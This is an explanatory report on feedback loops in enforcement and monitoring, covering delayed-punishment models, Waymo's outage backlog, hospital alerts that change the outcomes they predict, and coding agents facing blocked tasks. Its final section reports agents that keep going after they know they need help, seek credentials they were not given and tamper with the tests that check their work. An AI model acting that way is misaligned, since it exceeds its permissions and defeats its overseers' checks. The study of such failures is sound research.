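If the gain from breaking a rule is 0.5 and the penalty is 1, agents are indifferent between obeying and violating when the institution punishes half of all violations. With x_c = 0.5, this happens when the share of rule-breakers is x* = 0.5. Itkin proves that this equilibrium is always stable without delay. A rise in rule-breaking immediately brings more punishment, which makes rule-breaking unprofitable until its share falls back to x*.

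### The critical delay

For a small deviation u from the equilibrium, the equation reduces to

du/dt = −b × u(t − Δ), where b = k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)

The number b measures how strongly the institution's response pushes the population back. The deviation dies away as long as b × Δ is less than π/2, so the longest delay the equilibrium can tolerate is

Δ_c = π / (2 k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C))

With a = 0.5, C = 1, k = 10 and x* = 0.5, the denominator is 2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the critical delay is about 2.5 time units. Halving the sharpness to k = 5 doubles the critical delay to about 5.0. The table adds two more cases, and x_c = 0.5 in every case.

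| Sharpness k | Gain a | Punishment C | Equilibrium share x* | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 4.3 |

At the critical delay, one full oscillation takes four times as long as the delay, so punishment lags behaviour by a quarter of a cycle, which corresponds to the limit of π/2. As rule-breaking falls back through its equilibrium level, the institution is still responding to the peak and pushes rule-breaking further down at full strength. Rule-breaking then falls as far below equilibrium as it had risen above it, and the oscillation never dies out.

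A sharper response tolerates less delay because it moves the population further before the institution sees the effect. Suppose the institution reads a share of 0.6 instead of 0.5. With k = 5 it punishes 62 per cent of violations, and with k = 10 it punishes 73 per cent, so the incentive to stop is almost twice as strong. This helps when the reading is current, because a small deviation shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in 1.6 time units with the sharper response and in 3.2 with the gentler one. The critical delay is always about 1.57 times this correction time, so an institution that wants to correct deviations faster also has to observe them sooner.

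The monitor in the running example is an extreme case. Its on-off rule corresponds to an infinitely large k and a critical delay of zero, which is consistent with it oscillating even when its readings are current.

Harsher punishment also makes the equilibrium more fragile. In the third row, doubling the penalty reduces rule-breaking from 50 to 39 per cent but shortens the critical delay from 2.5 to 1.8. The last row contradicts Itkin's further claim that the critical delay shortens as the gain from rule-breaking grows. With these values, the delay is shortest when the gain is half the penalty, because the equilibrium then lies on the steepest part of the punishment curve, and it lengthens as the gain grows further.

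When the delay exceeds the critical value, the share of rule-breakers settles into a limit cycle, a repeating oscillation of bounded size. The swings start from zero at the critical delay and widen steadily as the delay increases. This transition is called a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. Earlier researchers had found Hopf bifurcations in similar equations, and Itkin proves that the supercritical kind occurs for every punishment curve in this S-shaped family that has a mixed equilibrium. When he solved the full equation numerically with a critical delay of about 0.47, the oscillations began where the formula predicts. When he let the population change in discrete steps instead of continuously, they began at shorter delays, and longer steps reduced the critical delay further.

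Some models of delayed adaptation have no critical delay. Itkin cites a 2012 paper by Ryota Iijima on a class of discrete models in which the mixed equilibrium stays stable however long the delay. A designer therefore cannot assume that every system has a critical delay, because that depends on how the particular population responds.

### Three kinds of simulated agent

The equation treats the population as well mixed. Itkin also simulated 240 agents in six communities, with many links within each community and few between them. At each step, an agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and more radical choices brought larger rewards. The institution averaged the agents' activity into a single alarm level and punished agents with a probability that depended on the alarm level some number of steps earlier.

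The agents decided in one of three ways:

- Fixed-policy agents chose at random with constant probabilities, including an 8 per cent chance of radical behaviour, whatever the institution did.
- Reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on the delayed alarm, their neighbours' behaviour and whether they had just been punished. They kept no memory from one step to the next.
- Learning agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of how well each action had paid off in each of 36 situations, and usually chose the action with the highest estimate.

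Itkin ran each combination of agent and delay 50 times for 500 steps, with k = 10. He counted a run as a runaway if the share of radical agents exceeded 40 per cent at any point in the second half. A runaway here is a large bounded oscillation, not a population that escapes control altogether. The average share over the second half was at most 30 per cent in every runaway.

| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
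|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents show the effect of delay most clearly. Without delay, all 50 runs were stable. With a delay of two steps, 90 per cent were still stable, but with three steps, 62 per cent were runaways. The critical delay of 2.5 calculated above falls between two and three only by coincidence, because the simulation's steps do not correspond to the equation's time units. When the alarm drops, all the reactive agents turn radical at once, and the punishment arrives after they have turned and continues after they have stopped.

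The fixed-policy agents never produced a runaway, but this is a poor kind of stability because the institution cannot influence them. They ignore punishment, so there is no feedback loop for the delay to destabilise. They also chose radical behaviour so rarely that a share above 40 per cent was very unlikely from the start.

Itkin concludes that learning protects against delay, because an agent that remembers past punishment does not exploit every quiet moment. In his set-up, each new experience moves the agent's estimate only a tenth of the way towards the latest result, so a short spell without punishment changes little. The results support his conclusion only in part. With delays of four steps or more, the learning agents did much better than the reactive ones. With no delay, only about 42 per cent of the learning agents' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs.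 The experiment also compares one threshold rule with one learning algorithm instead of varying memory alone, so some other difference between the two could explain part of the gap.

The percentages also depend on how Itkin defines a runaway and how densely the network is connected. When a runaway required a share above 50 per cent, the figure for reactive agents at a delay of 20 fell from 96 to 64 per cent. In a more densely connected network, 27 per cent of reactive runs were runaways even without delay. The three kinds of agent stayed in the same order under delay in both checks.

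As the formula predicts, runaways increased with sharpness. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, they rose from 16 per cent at k = 3 to 64 per cent at k = 40, with half of that rise between k = 7 and k = 10. But the change was gradual, whereas the equation has a sudden threshold. An operator who gradually lengthened the delay would see slightly larger swings each time and might mistake them for ordinary variation.

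The problem remained when the institution could adapt. Itkin let a learning regulator choose how strongly to enforce, using the same delayed alarm. Over 50 runs with a delay of six steps, runaways fell from 32 to 20 per cent, while milder oscillations rose from 32 to 40 per cent. Differences this small could be due to chance, and Itkin presents them as exploratory. The regulator learned which level of enforcement had worked in the past, but it did not estimate the present state from its own recent decisions, the step that corrected the delayed monitor in the running example.

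### Late information and wrong information

A monitor's information may be wrong as well as late. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026), a companion study, added a classifier that labels each agent's content as harmless, productive or dangerous, and sometimes mislabels it. Itkin combined seven delays, from 0 to 14 steps, with four levels of classifier error, from none to frequent false alarms or frequent misses, and ran each combination 50 times.

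Delays and classification errors had separate effects. Runaways occurred in 6 per cent of runs at delays of up to four steps, 16 per cent at six steps and 30 per cent at eight, with almost no difference between an error-free classifier and a poor one. The classifier's errors raised a different measure, which combines the harm from missing dangerous agents who link communities, the harm from wrongly flagging other agents in those positions, and the burden of enforcement itself. Frequent false alarms roughly doubled this measure at every delay, from about 0.043 to 0.092. Itkin concludes that a regulator with both problems has to fix each separately, since neither faster action nor a better classifier will solve both the oscillation and the wrong labels.

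However, the model's construction largely explains this separation. The alarm that drives the oscillation uses the agents' actual behaviour, not the classifier's labels. The labels affect only how much extra punishment falls on agents who link communities, about 12 per cent of the population, so classification errors can hardly affect the delayed loop. Many real monitors compute their alarm from the same classifier that picks out individual cases. In those systems, a burst of false positives could itself start a crackdown. Itkin also notes that in other models, delay and random error can reinforce each other.

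One independent researcher wrote both studies and did not calibrate the model against any real institution. The algebra behind the critical delay is sound for the equation as written, and the running example shows the same failure without any assumptions about a population. A designer can therefore conclude that delay, sharpness and severity have to be considered together, and that a rule that works on current readings may oscillate on old ones. The figures of 96 and 66 per cent do not apply to a content platform or a fleet of AI agents, nor does the ranking of learning agents above reactive ones, which rests on a single example of each. Real delay may also make enforcement ineffective. The companion study cites a calibrated simulation of social media by Truong and colleagues (2025), in which removing illegal content became almost useless once the delay exceeded about two weeks.

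### When every intervention needs a reviewer

Itkin's delay is a constant. If a person has to review each intervention, the delay depends on how many the monitor has already made.

Suppose reviewers can answer 10 requests a minute and the monitor normally sends them 8. An unusual event raises the number to 12 for an hour. The backlog grows by 2 a minute and reaches 120, so a request that arrives at the end of the hour waits 12 minutes. After the event, the backlog shrinks by only 2 a minute, so it takes another hour to clear. During that time the monitor is also slow to respond to unrelated problems.

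A backlog can also generate new requests. Suppose that systems waiting for an answer get in each other's way, and every ten of them cause one extra request a minute. A backlog of 20 then raises the rate from its normal 8 requests a minute to 10, the most the reviewers can handle. A smaller backlog shrinks, but a larger one keeps growing even after the original event is over. Faster reviewers raise this threshold without removing it. If they could answer 12 requests a minute, the threshold would be 40.

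AI agents that must wait for a person's approval can form the same kind of queue. A late answer may also concern a situation that no longer exists, which is a good reason to recheck an approval when the case has changed. Bhadane and colleagues' controller does this.

Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution introduced during early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came in a spike. The resulting backlog delayed some replies, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

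According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began returning cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections while they waited. At about 5.55 pm the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

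Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. Waymo also points out that the count includes stops for ordinary traffic and for congestion caused by the outage, so it does not measure how many cars were waiting for a reply. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

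The checks worked at first because the cars seldom all needed them at once. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each of the 829 cars had sent one request within the same few minutes, and each reply had taken a minute, 70 people would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all, with nobody left for other cities. A power cut creates this kind of demand because every car in the area faces the same uncertainty.

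Waymo's account supports one direction of the loop, in which requests slowed the replies, waiting cars blocked the road, and traffic got worse. It does not establish that the worse traffic then produced more requests, as the example's tipping point requires. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society makes this plausible by noting that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could depend on which car moved first. Remote staff who treat each car as a separate case may find such a jam hard to clear.

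The delay also held up the people trying to deal with its effects. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Stopping to wait is cautious when only one car does it, but it is hazardous when the car is in the path of an ambulance. The cars' rule for handling uncertainty did not account for how many others were following it at the same time.

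Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo's remedies address both. The company now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can act before a long queue forms. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in such a region need not contact remote staff at dark signals.

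This shortens the queue by removing the human check in the conditions that most often triggered it. Its safety depends on how well the cars judge dark intersections by themselves. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but the figure does not separate crossings a person confirmed from those a car made alone.

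## Hospital risk alerts that prevent the events they predict

Waymo's records show what each car did, but when a hospital alert leads to treatment, the records cannot show what would have happened to the patient without treatment. A deterioration that treatment prevented is never recorded, whereas a guardrail on an AI agent can log an attempted violation that it blocked.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and an alert flags 100 of them. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, and so would 18 of the other 900. Staff treat all 100 flagged patients, which keeps 30 of the 40 from deteriorating.

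| Measure | If nobody acts on the alerts | If staff treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
| Deteriorations among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients whom the alert flagged) | 69% | 36% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three accuracy measures fall, even though the alert flags the same patients and the treatment it prompts has prevented more than half of the hospital's deteriorations. The alert's predictions are self-defeating because acting on them makes the predicted events less likely. If the treatment had prevented all 40 cases, the alert's precision would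 be zero.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this bias in a simulation. When alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was about 40 per cent below its true value and observed precision about 65 per cent below, though the model had not changed. The share of unflagged patients who stay well is unaffected, as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. In the example, it is 98 per cent in both columns.

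This bias complicates the figures that hospitals report from live use. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) followed 2,625 patients over three months, of whom 86 deteriorated. Precision was 45 per cent for the model's amber alerts and 60 per cent for its red ones, compared with 16 to 23 per cent for NEWS2, a standard score based on vital signs. If staff prevented some deteriorations after an alert, the model's true precision was higher. The same applies to NEWS2, so part of the gap could reflect how staff respond to each rather than how well each predicts.

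### Retraining on treated patients

A hospital that misreads these figures might abandon a useful alert. Retraining the model on the same records can do harm even if everyone reads the figures correctly. Suppose a similar group of 100 high-risk patients arrives each year, the alert fires when the predicted risk is at least 20 per cent, and the hospital refits the model every year using only the latest year's records.

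| Year | Predicted risk | Alert | Deteriorations among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | no | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 10 |
| 4 | 10% | no | 40 |

In the first year's records, only 10 per cent of patients with these features deteriorated. The refitted model therefore raises no alert in the second year, and 40 patients deteriorate. On average, 25 patients deteriorate each year, compared with 10 if the hospital had kept the original model.

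Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated such effects using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed a model and how well the resulting treatment worked. They held sensitivity at 90 per cent and measured specificity, which for a model that predicts death is the share of survivors it does not flag. After one retraining, the model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity.

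Models also interfered with each other. A mortality model built after the hospital began using an acute kidney injury model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. When the two ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. A hospital can therefore degrade a model it never retrains by acting on another model's predictions. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case.

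*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) evaluated three uses of such models over four years, at a specialised and a general hospital, and assessed the consequences for clinical decisions as well as the models' performance. Assessing both matters because a steady AUC does not show that a model is helping. The AUC can also stay steady when staff ignore the model, when the treatment does not work, or when the model harms patients.

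### Accurate models that harm patients

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. The model predicts 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0 per cent. Even if ECMO improves enough to save these patients, the records will not show the improvement, because none of them receives ECMO.

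*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that a prediction can also be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment after a fatal prognosis, and the patient would have died anyway. The prognosis was correct and did not cause the death, but nobody can tell this from the record, because it would look the same if treatment would have saved the patient.

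Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a harmful model stays accurate in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

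Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Under the new policy, the 60 still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing tumours do. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the 20 extra deaths widen the survival gap between the groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In that setting, the change in AUC shows whether the model helped, but how to interpret the change depends on the treatment policy before and after the model was introduced.

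| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | treat no one | harmful | beneficial |
| High-risk patients | treat everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Low-risk patients | treat no one | beneficial | harmful |
| Low-risk patients | treat everyone | harmful | beneficial |

The deterioration alert belongs in the top row, where a falling AUC is a good sign, and the radiotherapy model belongs in the bottom row. In numerical experiments, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC even without extreme treatment effects. The researchers offer the table for checking past deployments, not for approving new ones. Few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and outside the simple setting a fall in AUC may just mean that the model does not suit the new patients.

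A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a risk of 40 per cent, 40 per cent have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect. In the example, if 40 of the flagged patients still deteriorated once staff were responding to the alerts, the alerts would be useless. Yet they say that guidance from American and European medicines regulators on monitoring deployed models concentrates on predictive performance.

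### Why a stable model can be a bad one

The yearly retraining in the example never settles on one model. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt developed a theory of when such retraining does settle in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. In their theory, the data distribution D(θ) depends on the model's parameters θ because people act on the model's predictions, whereas machine learning usually assumes a fixed distribution. Each retraining chooses the model with the lowest average error on data collected while the previous model was in use.

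A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that the other model would itself produce:

stable: θ_S minimises error(θ, D(θ_S)) over θ

optimal: θ_O minimises error(θ, D(θ)) over θ

To see the difference, suppose that staff no longer treat on an all-or-nothing basis. They give more treatment the higher the predicted risk p, up to full treatment at 40 per cent. The share of the 100 high-risk patients who deteriorate is then

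R(p) = 0.40 − 0.75p

If the first prediction is 40 per cent, successive retrainings change it to 10, 32.5, 15.6 and then 28.3 per cent. The predictions approach 22.9 per cent, where the prediction matches the outcome, so retraining no longer changes the prediction.

| Model | Predicted risk | Amount of treatment | Patients who deteriorate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 23% | 57% of full | 23% | 0.176 |
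| Optimal | 31% | 78% of full | 17% | 0.160 |
| Accurate about untreated risk | 40% | full | 10% | 0.180 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated on its own data, but 23 patients deteriorate, instead of the 10 who would have with full treatment. The records don't show this problem. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

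The "optimal" model is the one with the lowest predictive error, which it achieves by overstating risk. It predicts 31 per cent when only 17 per cent will deteriorate, but the higher prediction leads to more treatment, which makes deterioration rarer and therefore easier to predict. The survey calls this steering, as opposed to learning. The optimal model is not the best one for patients. If the treatment itself carries little risk, the best of the three for them is the one with the highest error. A hospital that wants fewer deteriorations therefore has to measure them directly.

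Perdomo and his co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β how strongly the slope of the error depends on the data. Each retraining leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to the stable model. With squared error, γ equals β, so the condition for convergence is that ε is below 1. In the example, ε is 0.75. If staff gave full treatment at a predicted risk of only 20 per cent, ε would be 1.5, and the predicted risk would end up alternating between 10 and 25 per cent with each retraining. A sharper response makes the loop harder to settle, as in Itkin's model of delayed punishment.

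An on-off alert is the extreme case, because a tiny change in the prediction can switch treatment on or off for the whole group. No single prediction is stable, because any prediction of 20 per cent or more leads to a rate of 10 per cent, and any lower prediction leads to a rate of 40 per cent.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoided this problem by allowing a mixture of models. They studied no-regret algorithms, which update a model repeatedly and whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They proved that choosing at random among the models such an algorithm produces over T rounds gives a mixture that is stable to within Regret/T, where regret is the algorithm's total error beyond that of the best single model. The result holds however people respond to the predictions. It also removes the need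 to find a single stable model, which can be computationally intractable when predictions strongly affect the data.

Retraining on all past records, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm for squared error. If the hospital with the on-off alert did this, starting from one year of records without alerts, its yearly predictions would be 40, 25, 20, 17.5, 22, 20 and 18.6 per cent, and would settle around 20. The alert would fire in about two years out of three, and an average of 20 patients would deteriorate each year. The predictions would be right on average, and fewer patients would deteriorate than the 25 from using only the latest records, but still twice the 10 that the hospital would have had by never retraining. The theorem guarantees a stable mixture of models, which can be as bad for patients as a single stable model.

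A hospital can sometimes work out the untreated risk from a sequence of retrained models, without withholding alerts or treatment from anyone. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to do this with three successive models if outcomes respond linearly to predictions. With graded treatment, the first three predictions were 40, 10 and 32.5 per cent. A fall of 30 points in the prediction raised the next one by 22.5, so each point of predicted risk lowers the observed risk by 0.75 points. The observed risk was 10 per cent when the prediction was 40, so the untreated risk is 10 + 0.75 × 40 = 40 per cent. The calculation fails if the patients or the quality of treatment also change between retrainings, and such changes are the usual reason for retraining.

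Hardt also proves that penalising large predictions can make retraining converge when the feedback is otherwise too strong. That suits a video site, where the order of the recommendations matters more than the predicted values. In a hospital that treats patients according to those values, the penalty would stabilise the predictions but make them too low. With a penalty equal to the square of the prediction, the example would settle at a predicted risk of 14.5 per cent, and 29 patients would deteriorate.

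### Estimating what would have happened

An evaluation based on ordinary records has to separate the effect of treatment from the patient's underlying risk. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when they use a model. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends tracking every patient affected by predictions.

Such records are necessary for most corrections, but not sufficient. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, point out that even a complete record of treatments does not show how far the score influenced each decision. Flagged patients who went untreated are also not representative of the rest. Suppose staff treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients and leave 20 who look well, of whom two deteriorate. That 10 per cent rate is a poor guide to how many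 of the other 80 would have deteriorated without treatment, because staff treated those patients for looking worse.

Another proposal, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves the model with less data to learn from. With a deterioration alert, most of the down-weighted data would come from high-risk patients, the group the model most needs to learn about.

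Ansari and colleagues instead correct the measured accuracy, using a separate estimate of how well the treatment works:

true precision = observed precision − (effect of the alerts on the overall event rate) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points for the 10 per cent of patients who are flagged and treated, so the alerts lower the overall rate by 3 points. Dividing those 3 points by the 10 per cent flagged gives 30 points, and adding that to the observed precision of 10 per cent gives the true precision of 40 per cent. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment lowered the risk by only 20 points, it would calculate a precision of 30 per cent.

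The corrected figures closely tracked the true ones in the simulations. But estimating the treatment's effect from records requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and nobody can test that assumption. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it cannot be used for alerts that a hospital recalculates throughout the day.

A model can also predict risk under a stated treatment policy, for instance 40 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it. This removes the ambiguity that van Geloven and colleagues found in QRISK3, and a successful treatment no longer makes the patient look low-risk at the next retraining. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such models but note that they ideally need data from randomised trials. Models built from ordinary records depend on the same untestable assumption. Ansari and colleagues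 warn that adding treatment as another input to an ordinary model can make matters worse, because doctors treat sicker patients and the model may then associate treatment with higher risk.

A randomised trial of the alert avoids these assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour cluster trials, which randomly assign groups of staff to have access to the model or not, then compare their patients' outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) cites the CONCERN trial, in which an early-warning system reduced deaths by 35.6 per cent and the length of hospital stays by 11.2 per cent. Comparing the same hospitals before and after the system was introduced would have mixed its effect with that of any other change over the period.

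Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients or the treatments may have changed. They also test the model and the staff's response together. If patients do no better, the model may be inaccurate, staff may have ignored it, or the treatment may not work.

### Withholding some alerts

A trial shows whether an alert helps, but the hospital also needs data to update the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital produces no score. These patients receive the usual care, and the hospital retrains the model only on their data.

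In the example, estimating the untreated risk of 40 per cent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, requires about 90 high-risk patients. If none of them received the treatment, about 27 more would deteriorate than if all had been treated. That number would be lower to the extent that doctors recognised the danger without an alert.

The hold-out set can be a small share of a large population. Under typical assumptions about how models improve with data, its best size grows with the square root of the population, so with 100 times as many patients it needs to be only ten times as large. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, it was about 10,000, or 2.6 per cent. This estimate is rough because they used synthetic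 data for part of the calculation, and because their published formula sets treated women's risk at 37 per cent of their untreated risk, while the figure from the evidence they cite is 63 per cent.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) set out the objection to hold-out sets in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. A doctor should use all available information for the patient's benefit, but a hold-out set withholds some of it to benefit others, usually without the patient's knowledge. Researchers normally justify randomisation in medical trials by equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which option is better. A hospital that already believes its risk score helps patients cannot use equipoise to justify a hold-out set.

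Defenders reply that every alternative also harms someone. If the hospital never updates the model, or updates it on treated patients, the scores become less accurate for everyone, whereas a hold-out set confines most of the lost accuracy to a small group. Doctors still assess those patients and can give them any treatment. Defenders add that random selection spreads the burden fairly.

Asking patients for consent would answer much of the objection, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data could be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Choosing whole hospitals at random would give everyone in the same hospital the same care, though care would differ between hospitals.

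How convincing these replies are depends on how quickly a missed warning does harm. Chislett and colleagues consider a hold-out set defensible for SPARRA, which gives family doctors in Scotland a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. The score is one consideration among many, and doctors usually have time to act without it. Chislett and colleagues reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its estimate every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital. A missed case of sepsis can kill, and the patients are often too ill to give meaningful consent.

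Hospitals tend to need accurate scores most where withholding them is most dangerous. For a sepsis alert, the hospital has to either rely on causal estimates, which depend on untestable assumptions, or accept a model that gradually becomes less accurate.

The easiest time to randomise access to a risk model is when it is first introduced, because nobody yet knows whether it helps. Researchers in Wales did this for a model that predicts emergency admissions. They used a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the model, in an order decided by chance. But later updates need new data from patients without a risk score, and if the trial has shown that the model works, uncertainty about its benefit can no longer justify withholding it.

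## Coding agents after an action is blocked

A guardrail is a monitor that checks an AI agent's inputs, outputs or actions. It affects the agent directly, whereas a hospital alert affects a patient only through the staff who act on it. After a block, the agent has the same goal but fewer permitted ways to reach it. The refusal also becomes part of its context, the text the model reads before choosing each action. The agent may then repeat the action, find another permitted route, try to get around the restriction, ask for help or give up. Blocking can therefore push the agent towards riskier actions even when the guardrail classifies every action correctly.

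### Repair tasks that an agent cannot finish alone

The largest experiment on this question used faults instead of refusals. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 solvable software repair tasks from ten Python projects and placed obstacles in the agent's working environment. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, has twelve kinds of obstacle, which call for different responses:

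- Six kinds require outside help. For example, the agent may lack permission to change the source code, or the disk may be full.
- Three kinds prevent testing but leave the repair possible, so the agent should save its work and report that it is untested.
- Two kinds clear after one or two failed attempts, so the agent should simply try again.
- In the last kind, the bug is already gone, and the agent should say so.

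To handle both temporary and permanent obstacles, an agent has to keep trying after the first error but eventually give up.

Chen and colleagues also fixed in advance what evidence would show an agent that it needed help. If the agent cannot change the source code, for instance, it must have had an edit refused and must also have either seen that another account owns the files or tried and failed to change the permissions. A program applied these rules to the log of each run and marked the step at which the evidence became sufficient.

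Eight models produced 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps. In half of these runs, the agent could run commands, edit files and declare the task finished. Within that half, 98.6 per cent of the runs that needed outside help reached the marked step, after 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and 33.5 per cent of the runs used up the budget. Without an obstacle, only 1.5 per cent of runs reached a limit.

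Some agents also made unsafe requests, either seeking credentials they had not been given or interfering with the tests meant to check their work. The researchers counted these requests even when the system refused them. Of the runs that needed help, 3.8 per cent contained at least one unsafe request, and all of these requests came after the marked step. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had sufficient evidence at step 13, sought access improperly at step 69, interfered with the tests at step 74 and ran out of steps at 80.

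The timing alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about five out of six calls came after the marked step anyway. The same tasks under easier conditions provide a better comparison. The agents made no unsafe requests in 816 runs without an obstacle or in 1,632 runs with a temporary one. Since the researchers chose the obstacles, this is good evidence that being unable to finish caused the unsafe requests. Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards finished tasks, but they did not vary the training.

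### A permitted way to stop

In the other half of the runs, the agents also had a tool for asking a human for help, and were told to use it for lasting problems they could not solve themselves. Using it ended the run and filed a ticket describing the obstacle, the evidence and the help needed. Budget exhaustion fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after the marked step fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent. (The first figure is 34.0 instead of 33.5 because this comparison leaves out tasks on which either run lacked sufficient evidence.) The agents reached that evidence no earlier with the tool than without it, so the tool changed how they responded to it.

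The table gives the results for the runs that needed outside help, first without the tool and then with it.

| Model | Budget used up | At least one unsafe request | Asked a human, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 0.9% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 3.3% → 0% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% → 12.2% | 18.0% → 4.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% → 0.5% | 4.2% → 0% | 93.7% |
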